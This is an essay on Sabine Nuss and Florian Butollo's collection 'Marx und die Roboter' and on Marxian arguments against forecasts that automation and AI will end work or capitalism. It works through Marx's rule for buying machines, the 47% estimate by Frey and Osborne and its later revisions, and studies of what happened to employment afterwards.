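# Sabine Nuss's Marxian critique of claims that automation will end work or capitalism

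## Sabine Nuss, "Marx und die Roboter" and the claim that work is ending

Sabine Nuss is a German political scientist who writes about Karl Marx, private property and digital technology. She and the sociologist Florian Butollo edited *Marx und die Roboter*, an essay collection that the Berlin publisher Karl Dietz Verlag released in 2019 and Pluto Press in English in 2022. The collection responds to two predictions, that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) will make human labour unnecessary and that they will carry society beyond capitalism. Nuss and Butollo reject both in their usual form. In their view, a machine's effect on work depends on the capitalist relations in which a firm uses it, above all on who owns it and whether replacing a worker with it is profitable.

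Nuss was managing director of Karl Dietz Verlag when the book appeared, and the biographical note in Butollo and Nuss's *Marx and the Robots* still lists her in that post in February 2022. According to Eurozine's author profile, *Sabine Nuss*, she had earlier edited PROKLA, a German journal of critical social science, and run the political communication department of the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the left-wing party Die Linke. In Nuss and Theine (2023), *Kapitalismus, Eigentum, Medien*, an essay on media ownership, she describes herself as a freelance author and publicist. Since then she has written the preface to Pfaff's *Vergesellschaftung und die sozialökologische Frage* (2024), a volume on bringing property into common ownership, and published *Der verdrängte Kapitalismus*, a book of conversations about anti-fascist economic policy.

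Nuss wrote about property well before she wrote about robots. She covered downloading and theft in 2002, and property conflicts in "informational capitalism" in *All rights reversed?* (2006). A 2007 review in the Berlin weekly Jungle World sets out the main argument of her book *Copyright & Copyriot*, which dates from the same period. Nuss objects to defending free copying on the grounds that digital files, unlike loaves of bread, are not scarce. In her view, this defence concedes that property is justified wherever goods are scarce, which covers most goods, and it keeps the debate on distribution when capitalism is first of all a way of producing things. Her 2020 essay, which *APuZ 41/2020 kurz gefasst* (2020) summarises for Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), argues that the idea that a person can own something is not natural and developed over centuries.

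The claim that automation will produce abundance and so dissolve capitalism is roughly the argument made about file copying, applied on a larger scale. Nuss had already been objecting to the file-copying version for more than ten years.

### The volume

The publisher's description of *Marx und die Roboter* (2019; second German edition, July 2019) opens with opposing views of technological change. Some people warn that living labour will disappear and that human beings will finally be replaceable. Others see growth, an advantage for the national economy, or even a new chance to overcome capitalism. The editors then ask how an analysis in Marx's tradition would explain the change and how much of it is new.

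The book has seventeen chapters after the introduction. The first, by the sociologist Judy Wajcman, is titled "Automation: Is It Really Different This Time?" and is separate from the other sixteen, which are divided into four parts. The first part covers theory and history, and includes what Dorothea Schmidt calls a fact check of Marx's account of the Industrial Revolution. The second is about robots in factories and on farms. The third includes Butollo's own chapter, on digital networks and global supply chains, and others on software and on measuring workers' feelings. The fourth is about platform companies and AI, and ends with a chapter by Georg Jochum and Simon Schaupp on economic planning. Two chapters had already appeared in journals: Wajcman's in the *British Journal of Sociology* and the one by Kim Moody, an American writer on labour, in *Historical Materialism*.

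The contents pages of *Marx und die Roboter* credit Nuss only with the introduction, which she wrote with Butollo, and with none of the seventeen other contributions. Moody's explanation of why firms leave many jobs to people and Christine Gerber's description of the labour process on crowdworking platforms are therefore their own arguments, and Nuss is responsible for them only as an editor who chose to print them.

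Wimmer (2019), reviewing the book in *Karl Marx und die Roboter*, found the same analysis running through all the chapters, that capital's drive to produce more cheaply gives people worse jobs rather than less work. This may slightly overstate the contributors' agreement, since Jochum and Schaupp discuss whether digital control technology could make democratic planning possible, a more hopeful question than most of the others ask. Wimmer also reported the editors' charge that writers on both left and right make a fetish of technology by crediting machines with powers that really come from relations between people, such as ownership and wage labour. He added that the contributors see digitalisation less as an upheaval than as a hesitant search. His main complaint was that a reader learns nothing from the book about how workers might organise and resist.

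### Rifkin's version of the thesis

The end-of-work thesis holds that technology will permanently remove the need for most paid human labour. Its classic statement is *The End of Work* (1995) by the American social theorist Jeremy Rifkin, who argued for it more fully than almost anyone. Nuss and Butollo oppose this view, but their publisher attributes the prediction to nobody by name and Rifkin does not appear in the chapter titles, so it would be wrong to call their volume a reply to him.

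Kosar (2024), in *Marx, Automation and the Future of Work*, outlines Rifkin's argument that automation was, for the first time in history, systematically shutting human labour out of production. Rifkin held that intelligent machines would take over countless jobs and push millions of office and factory workers into unemployment or the bread line. Work would dwindle and then end across the industrialised world, probably in less than a century.

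Rifkin knew that machines had destroyed jobs before and that employment had recovered. He thought it had recovered because another sector had always hired the displaced workers. When tractors and harvesters replaced farm workers, factories took them in, and when factories automated, shops and offices did. By the 1990s, he argued, computers were for the first time cutting jobs in farming, manufacturing and services at once. The only new sector he saw emerging, knowledge work, would employ a small elite and could not absorb everyone else.

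He proposed sharing out the remaining paid work by shortening the working week to thirty hours or so, so that employees got part of the productivity gain as free time. He also wanted to build up what he called the third sector, the voluntary and community organisations that belong neither to the market nor to the state. People with jobs would get a tax deduction for the hours they volunteered (a "shadow wage"), and people without jobs would get a "social wage" for community work, which the government would pay for partly out of a value-added tax. A reader of Nuss would first notice that this programme for living with the end of paid work leaves the ownership of the machines more or less unchanged.

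### A prediction with a long history

Rifkin was far from the first to predict this. In 1835 Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factory system, described an automatic organisation of factory labour that would, as Wimmer puts it, gradually make skilled work superfluous. Marx read Ure closely and quoted him in *Capital*. In *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, the historian Higbie (2012) traces the robot from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, a story of artificial workers and revolution, to the 1930s, by which time it had become a symbol of technological unemployment.

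Karsten Uhl's chapter of the volume is about the "factory without people", *die menschenleere Fabrik*. He usefully compares the visions of automation with the technological change of the twentieth century, which tests them against what happened. Pluto Press, introducing Butollo and Nuss, mentions that twentieth-century Marxists also predicted a workerless factory. The current debate reminded Wimmer of the "office without people" predicted in the 1980s. Kosar adds the French thinker André Gorz, who announced the end of the working class in a book published in English in 1982, and the sociologists Stanley Aronowitz and William DiFazio, who argued in *The Jobless Future*, at about the time of Rifkin's book, that high unemployment had become permanent. After 2010, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how many jobs were at risk, while the British journalist Paul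 Mason presented the end of work as something to hope for.

These forecasts made different claims, which matters when counting the failures. Ure was talking about skilled workers, and he was partly right. Machines did ruin a number of skilled trades in the nineteenth century, though paid work still grew enormously. The later predictions of a general and lasting shortage of work did worse. Kosar cites the economic historian Aaron Benanav, who looked at unemployment rates in several countries in 2019 and found no long-run technological unemployment. Unemployment rose in each crisis and later fell back.

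That history weakens the argument that people will soon have no paid work because machines can do particular tasks. Forecasters have made this argument many times and been wrong, so anyone who makes it again needs to explain what has changed.

Past failures do not prove that the next forecast will fail too. If paid work ever ends, somebody living ten years before that date would look back on the same unbroken run of failed predictions as somebody in a world where it never ends. Past failures are a guide to the future only so far as the reasons behind them still hold. The main reason was that displaced workers found other things to do which machines could not do as cheaply, and Rifkin's whole argument is that they are running out of such work. One can doubt him, since he was writing in 1995 and service employment did not collapse in the decades after, but the fact that Ure said something similar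 does not refute him. Strictly speaking, Rifkin's forecast has not expired, because "less than a century" from 1995 runs into the 2090s.

Both editions of the volume came out before ChatGPT, so its contributors were assessing industrial robots, platforms and an earlier generation of AI. Wimmer's description of the digitalisation debate as old wine in new bottles refers to the debate of 2019.

### Four terms from Marx

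Nuss and Butollo therefore cannot make their case from history alone. They also need a theory of why machines do not determine the future of work by themselves, and they take it from Marx. Four of his terms come up constantly, and the example of a bakery can explain most of them.

*Productive force* is the capacity to produce. It includes tools, knowledge and the way people organise their work, so robots and AI are part of it. A bakery increases its productive force when it buys an oven that holds twice as many loaves, but also when its bakers learn a better recipe or divide up the night shift more sensibly. The German word is *Produktivkraft*, which the English edition translates sometimes as "productive force" and sometimes as "productive power".

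*Relations of production* are the terms on which people produce: who owns the equipment, who works for whom, and under what conditions. Nuss and Theine explain the central relation with a distinction from German law. *Besitz*, possession, is actual control of a thing, while *Eigentum*, ownership, is the legal right over it. A tenant possesses her flat but does not own it. Factory workers likewise handle the machines every day, but someone else has the right to decide what the machines are for. Nuss and Theine think this arrangement is fairly recent. Until about five hundred years ago, the most important means of production was land, and serfs, though unfree, had direct access to it and lived off what they grew. Landowners then drove much of the rural population off the land, a process that lasted into the nineteenth century. The people they expelled became legally free and equal, but had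 to sell their labour to eat.

Ownership here means ownership of the means of production. Nuss and Theine say they are not criticizing the ownership of toothbrushes or fridges. This distinction is easy to miss. In the summer of 2021, Nuss tweeted that abolishing private property means giving something to everybody. She writes in *Expropriation Means Giving Everyone a Slice of the Pie* that the German word for private property became the country's top hashtag overnight, and that angry users called for the expropriation of her wallet and her car.

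*Living labour* is work that people are doing now. A baker's shift tonight is living labour, while the oven embodies the past labour of the steelworkers and fitters who made it. The book's German subtitle uses the phrase (*lebendige Arbeit*), but the English edition has "Human Labour", which loses the contrast with past labour. In Marx's vocabulary a robot is itself a product of work, so the end-of-work thesis becomes the claim that past labour will one day no longer need living labour. One reason for doubt, Wimmer argues, is that every app and every AI system needs chips, cables, masts and servers that someone has to make, maintain and replace. This is correct about the present, but it is little guide to how many people such work will need in future, especially if machines come to do much of it.

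*Surplus value* is the value workers add beyond their wages, and the employer keeps it. Suppose a baker's loaves sell for €500 in a day, and the flour, electricity and wear on the oven come to €300. The day's work has added €200. If the baker's wage is €120, the remaining €80 is surplus value. According to Marx, the whole €200 comes from the baker's living labour, and the oven only passes on its own cost, bit by bit. Most economists today disagree, because they think the oven also contributes to the output and at least part of the €80 is a return on the money tied up in it. The case against the end-of-work thesis depends less on this dispute than one might expect, because on either account the €80 goes to the owner, who decides whether to spend it on another baker or on a machine.

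## The argument that social relations, not machines, decide what happens to work

Butollo and Nuss open their introduction with a scene from Čapek's *R.U.R.* Domin, who runs the robot factory, asks a visitor named Helena what sort of worker is best. She suggests an honest and dedicated one, but he says the best worker is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs, so young Rossum left out of his artificial worker everything that had no direct use on the job. Industry buys the robots in huge numbers, the world economy changes, and the robots eventually revolt and destroy humankind. Domin's explanation matters more to an argument about capitalism than the revolt does, because his customers buy robots for being cheap.

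The editors accept that automation has changed work a great deal, citing car plants, chatbots on telephone hotlines, and software that now does part of the processing in banks and insurance companies and even some programming. They object to one way of explaining such changes, and their main example is the American journalist Kevin Drum. In "You Will Lose Your Job to a Robot", a 2017 article in *Mother Jones*, Drum predicted that intelligent robots would do our jobs at least as well as we do, more cheaply and reliably, and for 168 hours a week instead of 40. He concluded that "no capitalist in her right mind would continue to employ humans."

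According to Butollo and Nuss, this makes technology a fetish, a term they take from Marx's comparison of market society with idol worship. In stories like Drum's, technology arrives from outside society and overturns it, and nobody can do much about it. The editors call this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines social outcomes. Weis and Schadt (2023), in *Roboter haben keine Interessen* ("robots have no interests"), make the same criticism of the whole German debate, in which some people expect the end of work and others the end of capitalism. Both camps tend to talk about "digitalisation" as if it were a person who acts.

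Butollo and Nuss also direct the charge at Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), they argued that technology caused the polarisation of work since the 1980s, in which high-skilled and low-skilled jobs grew while those in between shrank. They said computers had taken over the routine tasks of clerks and machine operators. Butollo and Nuss reply that Brynjolfsson and McAfee entirely ignore the rapid deregulation of the Reagan era. Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, and the federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour for the rest of the decade while prices rose. Regardless of what computers can do, such decisions affect how little employers can pay and how many badly paid jobs are worth creating.

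This is a fair objection, but the editors give it only half a sentence and no figures, and they overstate what it shows. Deregulation and the spread of computers happened in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate using American figures alone. Middle-skilled jobs also declined in much of western Europe, including in countries with far stronger unions, which Reagan's policies can't explain. Deregulation probably explains the low pay of the jobs at the bottom better than it explains which occupations shrank.

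Butollo and Nuss find the same habit among critics of capitalism who warn of full automation and see an unconditional basic income as the only possible answer. These critics treat the loss of work as determined by technology and limit the role of politics to compensating people afterwards.

### From profit to jobs, step by step

In her chapter, as Wimmer reports it, Elena Louisa Lange separates the technical and material side of digitalisation (algorithms, artificial intelligence, computerised surveillance) from its socioeconomic side. In the earlier bakery example, the technical side of the new oven is how many loaves it bakes in an hour. The socioeconomic side is who bought it and with whose money, and whether the bakers now go home early, work a longer night or lose their jobs. These facts cannot be inferred from the oven's technical specifications. Lange's title, "Voracious Appetite for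 Surplus Labour", borrows a phrase from Marx's chapter on the working day. Marx thought that machinery often lengthened the working day, because an owner who has paid for an expensive machine loses money whenever it stands idle.

Put in steps, the editors' position comes to something like this:

1. Firms automate when they expect to profit from it. It isn't enough that a machine could do the job.
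2. Whether automation pays depends on wages, labour law, the demand for the product and what competitors do.
3. Whether displaced workers find other jobs depends on investment, working hours and government policy.
4. So no outcome for work follows from the technology alone.

Much of the evidence on profit comes from Kim Moody's chapter. According to Elaine Graham-Leigh's review of the English edition for the British socialist website Counterfire, Moody found that robots contributed to the loss of factory jobs but were not the main cause, and that firms gained more productivity from lean production, getting more work out of the people they already had, than from replacing them. Technology "does not introduce itself to the factory or warehouse", Moody writes. A manager has to raise the money for it and show that it will bring in more than it costs. Writing in 2017 and 2018, Moody thought automation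 would spread widely only after a long period of stable growth and rising profit rates, and he saw no sign of one.

Sabine Pfeiffer's interviews at companies that make lightweight robots show that firms don't always automate for profit. One manufacturer told her that managing directors often buy the robot because they have seen it at a trade fair and a golf partner already owns one, and that whether it makes economic sense is secondary. A development chief at another company complained that it had put millions into a robot for which no uses existed. These cases are still consistent with the argument that social relations decide what happens to work, since status among managers is a social relation too.

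The link between displaced workers and new jobs has less support. The editors' remark about Reagan bears on it, as does an argument by Aaron Benanav discussed in *Mythos der Maschine?* (Heiland, Schütt and colleagues, 2024). Benanav blames the weak demand for labour on a stagnating economy, in which industry has too much capacity and firms invest too little. If he is right, a worker who loses a job to a machine has good prospects in a fast-growing economy but not in a stagnant one.

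### Marx's rule for buying a machine

Marx states the claim about profit precisely in the chapter on machinery in the first volume of *Capital*, where he distinguishes when a machine makes sense for society from when it makes sense for a firm. Society saves labour whenever making and running the machine takes less labour than the machine replaces. A firm pays wages, which cover only part of the labour its workers do, so it buys the machine only if the machine costs less than the wages it saves.

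Suppose a machine costs 30 a year and replaces a worker who adds 50 of new value in that time. The units could be thousands of euros, but for Marx they also stand for amounts of labour. At a wage of 40, the firm would save 10 by buying the machine, so it does. At a wage of 25, it would lose 5, so it keeps the worker. The machine would save 20 units of labour in both cases.

| Wage | Yearly cost of machine | Labour saved | Firm's gain from buying | Does the firm buy? |
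|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| 25 | 30 | 20 | −5 | No |
| 40 | 2 | 48 | 38 | Yes |
| 25 | 2 | 48 | 23 | Yes |

If *c* is the yearly cost of the machine, *v* the wage and *s* the surplus value, the worker adds *v* + *s*. The machine saves labour if *c* < *v* + *s*, but a profit-seeking firm buys it only if *c* < *v*. The firm therefore rejects labour-saving machines in a cost range of width *s*. If the worker adds 50, this range runs from 40 to 50 at a wage of 40 and from 25 to 50 at a wage of 25, so the lower the wage, the wider the range of labour-saving machines the firm won't buy.

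Marx gave examples of this. Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine, he wrote, but the English didn't use it because the people who broke stones by hand earned so little. English wool spinners, by contrast, brought in a "piecing machine" because the Factory Acts had limited children under thirteen to half a day's work. The spinners mostly stopped hiring these children, he said, and with the machine one older child did the work of four or six younger ones.

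Awkwardly for trade unions, the rule implies that higher wages and better protection for workers bring machines in sooner. But it does support the editors against anyone who assumes that a machine will do a job because it can. The same machine, at the same price, replaces a worker in one country and goes unused in another.

The calculation takes the machine and its price as given. Pasquinelli (2024), in *Theorien der Automatisierung von der industriellen Fabrik bis zu KI-Plattformen*, finds this assumption in a group of Marxist theories, including Benanav's, that he calls value theories of automation. In these theories, technology develops by its own logic, and capital then selects the profitable inventions. Pasquinelli begins earlier, with how people divide up work. The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed his calculating engines in the 1820s and 1830s after studying how Gaspard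 de Prony, in France, had split the calculation of logarithm tables into simple steps for many human calculators. The engines copied this organisation of work. Pasquinelli reads Marx's account of steam in a similar way. On this reading, employers had already gathered wage workers into factories and adopted the steam engine because they needed a stronger source of power, so the engine did not create industrial capitalism.

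If Pasquinelli is right, social relations influence which machines exist as well as which ones firms buy. This extends the argument beyond the buying rule, but it explains where machines come from and offers little help to a worker competing with a finished one.

### When the machine costs almost nothing

If the cost of the machine falls from 30 to 2, the firm gains 38 by buying it when the wage is 40, and 23 when the wage is 25. It would buy the machine at any wage a person could live on. Firms still automate only for profit, as the argument assumes, but full automation is now the most profitable choice for nearly all of them. A government could still prevent it, for instance with a tax of 45 on each machine, but without such a law, differences in wages no longer protect anybody's job.

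This is the case Drum had in mind, and the charge of fetishism fits him badly because his sentence is about a choice capitalists make. An owner compares the cost of a robot with the cost of a person and picks the cheaper, as Domin's customers do. His reasoning follows Marx's rule and adds a forecast of the robot's price. To refute him, Butollo and Nuss would have to show that robots will not become as capable and cheap as he expects, or that something else will keep people in work if they do. They do neither in their answer to him, but call the idea a fetish and move on to Brynjolfsson and McAfee.

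The editors would gain little by arguing that machines are still too clumsy or too expensive. That may have been a good answer in 2019, but it implies that the future of work depends on what machines can do, which the editors deny.

The conclusion that no outcome follows from technology alone is still true here, but it doesn't show that machines are unimportant. A dropped match can't burn down a barn without oxygen, yet matches are still dangerous. If most firms everywhere are run for profit, then capitalist relations are rather like the oxygen. They are necessary for the result, but they were also there last year, and what has changed since is the machine.

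In the same chapter on machinery, Marx rejected the "compensation theory" of some economists of his day, who held that a machine which displaces workers also frees the capital to employ them elsewhere. Later in *Capital* he argued that as firms put a growing share of their capital into machines, their demand for workers grows more slowly than the capital itself. The result is an "industrial reserve army" of unemployed and half-employed people, which grows in slumps, shrinks in booms and holds down the wages of those who still have jobs.

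Marx did not expect work to end. He thought the total number of workers could go on rising while the reserve army of the unemployed grew, with employers drawing on the reserve whenever business picked up. The reserve army also slows automation by holding wages down. If unemployment pushes the wage from 40 to 25, a machine that costs 30 is no longer worth buying. Marx saw this in England, where machinery in some trades had made labour so cheap in others that employers there didn't bother with machines. But if the machine costs only 2, wages can't fall far enough to compete with it, and when business improves employers can buy more machines instead of hiring from the reserve.

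Graham-Leigh, drawing on Judy Wajcman's chapter, adds that the prediction of mass unemployment can make workers more compliant, partly as the reserve army does, even before any robots are introduced. People who believe that machines will soon replace everyone in their industry are less likely to refuse when a manager wants them to wear a fitness tracker around the office. This helps to explain why employers might like the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is true.

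Lange's reply applies even when machines are cheap. "Robots neither have to reproduce themselves, nor do they work for a wage," she writes. In Marx's theory, they therefore create no new value, any more than the bakery's oven does. Graham-Leigh concludes from this that profits across the whole economy must decline as machines replace people. She thinks capitalism would be harmed if it dispensed with human labour.

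She also explains why this has never stopped a firm from automating. In a hypothetical town full of bakeries, each owner employs one worker who adds 50 and earns 40, so the owner keeps 10. The first owner to install the machine that costs 2 still sells at the old price and keeps 48. The others then have to install it too or close. Once they all have it, competition lowers the price until the 48 has more or less vanished. The owners may well end up worse off than when they began, but none of them could have avoided this by keeping the baker.

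So even if Lange's reply is correct, it implies a crisis of profits, and the bakers are still unemployed. The reply also relies on Marx's theory of value much more than the rest of the argument does. An economist who rejects that theory will say that owners can keep making money without workers as long as something they own, such as land or a patent, stays scarce. The reply also fits awkwardly in a book that rejects the idea of machines carrying society beyond capitalism, because it implies that full automation would wreck the profit system.

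### Generative AI

Moody's case rests largely on the money a manufacturer must raise before it can install robots. Generative AI removes much of this obstacle for the firms that use it. In *Der Technologiewettlauf um Künstliche Intelligenz und seine Pathologien*, published in the German trade-union research journal *WSI-Mitteilungen*, Butollo (2025) notes that anyone can use the basic versions of the large language models for free, and that about a quarter of employees in Germany already used generative AI at work. The suppliers now make the large investments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of training GPT-4 at 100 million dollars.

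Butollo wrote this article alone. Nuss also had no part in PROKLA 217, the December 2024 issue on AI, which includes Pasquinelli's essay. Both the article and the issue apply the argument of the 2019 volume to AI.

In the editorial of that issue, Heiland and colleagues repeat the fetish charge, calling the excitement about AI a mythologising of technology. They quote the writer Dietmar Dath, who thinks anyone who says "*die* KI" ("the AI") has already fallen for the myth, because in German it sounds like a new female colleague. To show what the myth can be worth, they cite Banjo, a start-up that sold the state of Utah a policing system as AI for 20.7 million dollars, though the software contained none. Where the AI is real, they point to the low-paid people behind it, many of them in poor countries, who label training data, correct the output and check its quality.

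They reported that AI had seldom revolutionised work so far and had mostly taken over or supplemented rather trivial tasks. They expected gradual change with an open outcome, which employers and employees would bargain over in each workplace. The models have become far more capable since December 2024, so the point about trivial tasks is now dated. The point about bargaining holds up better, though bargaining helps employees only while the employer still needs them.

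Heiland and colleagues also quote Benanav, who wrote in 2023 that nobody knows whether software that helps people write code will raise or lower demand for programmers, since cheaper programming could release a backlog of orders. If a program that took a hundred hours of human work now takes fifty, and customers order three times as many, programmers work 50% more hours in total. This is a good reply to anyone who infers unemployment from the hours saved per program. But it holds only if people still do a fair part of each job. If the hundred hours shrink to one, customers would have to order a hundred times as many programs to keep the same people busy.

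Butollo argues that AI changes the content of jobs more than it replaces them. Experiments that find large productivity gains usually compare the same task with and without AI. In his view, they leave out what it costs a firm to adapt and the new tasks that appear once the tool exists. When the internet made it much faster to find information, people began to expect more information, and more recent information. His research team used an AI tool to turn a German funding application into an English podcast. Nobody lost work, because the team would never have made a podcast without the tool.

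This mechanism is real, and the podcast is a good example of it. But Butollo supports the general claim mainly by saying that new technology has worked this way in the past, and the historical record can't show what happens when machines can also do the new tasks. That happened with the podcast, where the new task appeared and the machine did nearly all of it.

His argument about money is stronger. He argues that tech companies' expectations of profit steer the development of AI far more than any idea of the common good. A language model isn't used up when somebody uses it, so its price has little to do with the cost of one more user. Suppliers earn what he calls technology rents, which depend on how badly customers need the product. In the table's terms, the machine may cost 2 to run, but a supplier without serious rivals can charge a firm 39 for replacing a worker who earns 40. The supplier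 then keeps 37 and the firm gains 1. With many rival suppliers, the price falls towards 2, and most of the gain goes first to the firm and later to its customers. If the workers owned the machine, they could keep the gain and take the time off. Ownership makes an enormous difference to who lives well, but the machine does the work in all these cases.

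## Job-loss forecasts and what has happened to employment

Frey and Osborne (2013) made the best-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take over. In *The Future of Employment*, they put 47% of American employment at high risk of automation. Journalists and governments repeated the figure for years. Judy Wajcman and Kim Moody, who contributed to *Marx und die Roboter*, dispute it.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

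Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do, to study 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs. Together with machine-learning researchers at Oxford, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, with a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks and a 0 if it couldn't. They labelled only occupations they felt sure about, and they assumed that the machines would have all the necessary data.

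An algorithm then used nine O*NET ratings for each occupation, covering things that the two researchers expected to be hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. It learned from the 70 labels how these ratings relate to a label of 1 or 0. It then gave every occupation a number *f* and converted this into a probability, *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). An *f* of 0 gives 50%, and an *f* of about 0.85 gives 70%, Frey and Osborne's threshold for high risk. The occupations above this threshold employed 47% of American workers in 2010.

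They tested the algorithm 100 times by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. The labels therefore follow a pattern, but the check doesn't test whether they are right.

The Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, think some of the Oxford group's labels are wrong. The group labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable, including accountants and auditors, whose job description includes interpreting accounts and giving advice. Coelli and Borland also object to the assumption about data, because finding things out is a large part of many of these jobs. Any mistake in the labels also affects the estimates for the other 632 occupations, because the algorithm bases them on what it learned from the 70.

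Even with perfect labels, the 47% would not be a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne write that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They leave out wages, the price of machines and regulation, and they point out that firms may adopt labour-saving inventions only where labour is scarce or capital is cheap. For example, cotton spinning in the eighteenth century was at first mechanised only in Britain, where wages were high relative to the cost of machinery. Marx would have accepted this argument. But Frey and Osborne also encouraged people to read the 47% as a forecast by writing that the occupations with high scores would probably be replaced by computers "relatively soon".

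### From 47% to 9%

Three years later, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) arrived at 9% for the United States in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They computed this figure from Frey and Osborne's own scores, but changed the unit of analysis from the occupation to the individual worker. They also argue that machines' abilities are overestimated, but the 9% doesn't depend on this.

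Frey and Osborne give everyone in an occupation the same score, for example 98% for bookkeeping clerks and 92% for retail salespeople. But people with the same job title do different tasks. Arntz and colleagues regard group work and face-to-face contact as hard to automate, and only 24% of the bookkeeping clerks and 4% of the salespeople do their work without either.

Arntz and colleagues took their data from PIAAC, an international survey in which workers report their own tasks. The survey records occupations only in broad categories, so each American in it matched several of Frey and Osborne's scores. Arntz and colleagues kept all the matching scores and estimated how they vary with tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the scores that fitted the estimate, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing, which produced a score for each worker.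 They used the same formula to score workers in 20 other countries, where the share at high risk ran from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Germany and Austria. An earlier study had applied the occupation scores directly to Germany and got 59%.

The result falls so far because they kept the 70% threshold. If a clerk's score drops from 98% to 69%, her job is no longer counted as high-risk, although 69% is still a high score. Very low scores also moved towards the middle, so the method finds fewer jobs that are almost immune. Some of this movement is a mathematical effect of regression, whose predictions vary less than the scores that went into it. The less the survey answers explain, the more the predictions bunch around the average. Part of the drop from 47% to 9% may therefore reflect the limits of the survey rather than jobs being hard to automate.

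Looking at tasks is still the better approach, but it treats the tasks as given, and employers can rearrange them. Frey and Osborne mention Kiva Systems, which put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way. Similarly, an online shop has no counter, so it doesn't need a machine that can chat with customers across one.

### The volume's replies

In her chapter in Butollo and Nuss, Wajcman reviews several books on automation and makes the same point about method, that Frey and Osborne rate occupations rather than the task content of individual jobs. She complains that people still cite the number despite heavy criticism of the method. She also doubts the technology itself, writing that artificial neural networks "do not 'learn' like we do" and that care robots can do far less than people claim. These robots are supposed to relieve a shortage of care workers,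 but she thinks the shortage might disappear if care work paid as well as coding.

Nuss's main worry is about power, and it doesn't depend on whether Frey and Osborne's estimate is right. She would rather people paid attention to the few corporations that own the computing power than to the moment when machines overtake us. A small, mostly male elite of engineers designs the systems, and she expects their values and biases to end up in the software.

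In *High Tech, Low Growth* (Moody 2018), the longer journal version of his chapter, Moody challenges job-loss forecasts on economic grounds. American commercial banks shed 111,700 jobs in the 1990s, about a sixth of what the consultants at Andersen had predicted, and by mid-2017 Moody found employment back at 97% of its 1990 level. Half of the country's 233,305 industrial robots were in the car industry in 2015, yet that industry employed 945,000 people in January 2017, 94% of its all-time high in 1978. As an example of productivity gains that needed no robots, he cites a California car plant run jointly by General Motors and Toyota, where managers raised the time people actually worked from 45 seconds in each minute to 57, or from 6 hours to 7.6 in an eight-hour shift.

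Moody's evidence that technical change was slowing down is less convincing. He measures it by the ratio of GDP to the value of the equipment stock, which grew by 1.8% a year in the 1980s, 0.9% in the 1990s, 0.3% from 2000 to 2009 and 0.08% from 2010 to 2015. But if a firm replaces workers with expensive machines and sells as much as before, its output per dollar of equipment falls. So a stagnating ratio is roughly what one might see if automation were speeding up. He also shows that computers and industrial machinery made up a shrinking share of spending on equipment. This is better evidence, though Frey and Osborne report that robots were getting about 10% cheaper every year, so the same money bought more of them. Moody admits that nobody can say precisely how many jobs technology destroyed, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that robots were not the main cause.

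Pfeiffer (2022), in *Productive power in concrete terms*, examines lightweight robots. German factories have mostly used large robots that work behind fences. The newer lightweight robots are supposed to work next to people and take on jobs that the old ones couldn't reach, as Humanistische Union's *Intelligente Roboter und die Humanisierung von Arbeit* explains. Makers of these robots admitted in Pfeiffer's interviews that they were short of uses for them, which suggests a slow start. Frey and Osborne presented Baxter, a 22,000-dollar robot that a worker could teach by guiding its arms, as a sign of what was coming, but its manufacturer closed in 2018 after sales fell short of expectations.

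Automation might make jobs worse even if it doesn't eliminate them. Wimmer, not Nuss, sums up the volume as "Not less work but worse jobs." According to Graham-Leigh, two of the chapters that support this are Felix Gnisa's, on how Uber's platform monitors and rates its drivers, and Phoebe Moore's, on the anxiety and burnout that tracking devices cause at work. These chapters show that software can make work worse, but showing that it does so on average would require comparing pay, hours and security in many occupations over time. More recently, Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, states the idea more generally, as a long decline in employment conditions rather than a single wave of layoffs.

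### What happened to the occupations at risk

Several researchers have checked how the threatened occupations fared. *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from ITIF, a technology-friendly think tank in Washington, compares Frey and Osborne's scores with American employment from 2013 to 2021. Insurance underwriters, listed as the most endangered occupation, grew by 16.4%, while recreational therapists, the safest, shrank by 8.9%. Overall, the riskier occupations did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the differences in growth. In a stricter test covering 2013 to 2018, Coelli and Borland found that the scores added no predictive value once they accounted for whether an occupation was routine, a distinction economists had been using for years.

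The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarizes the largest follow-up, in which Georgieff and Milanez studied 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. They used the OECD's task-based risk ratings to split 38 occupations into a riskier and a safer half. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half and by 18% in the safer half. Job growth was not slower in countries with more jobs at risk or in countries that installed more robots. Part of the growth everywhere was recovery from the financial crisis.

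Butollo (2026) opens *Das knappe Gut Arbeit*, a book on labour shortages that he wrote without Nuss, with what looks like this study. He reports that employment in the occupations with a high risk of automation grew by 6%, and takes this as a sign that the usual forecasts have little to do with reality. In the introduction, at least, he leaves out the 18% growth in the lower-risk half. If each half starts with 100 jobs, they end with 106 and 118, so the riskier half's share of employment fell even though no occupation disappeared. The OECD concludes that its ratings were good predictors of which occupations would grow more slowly. They were not perfect, since food preparation assistants had the highest risk and grew faster than every occupation except computer professionals.

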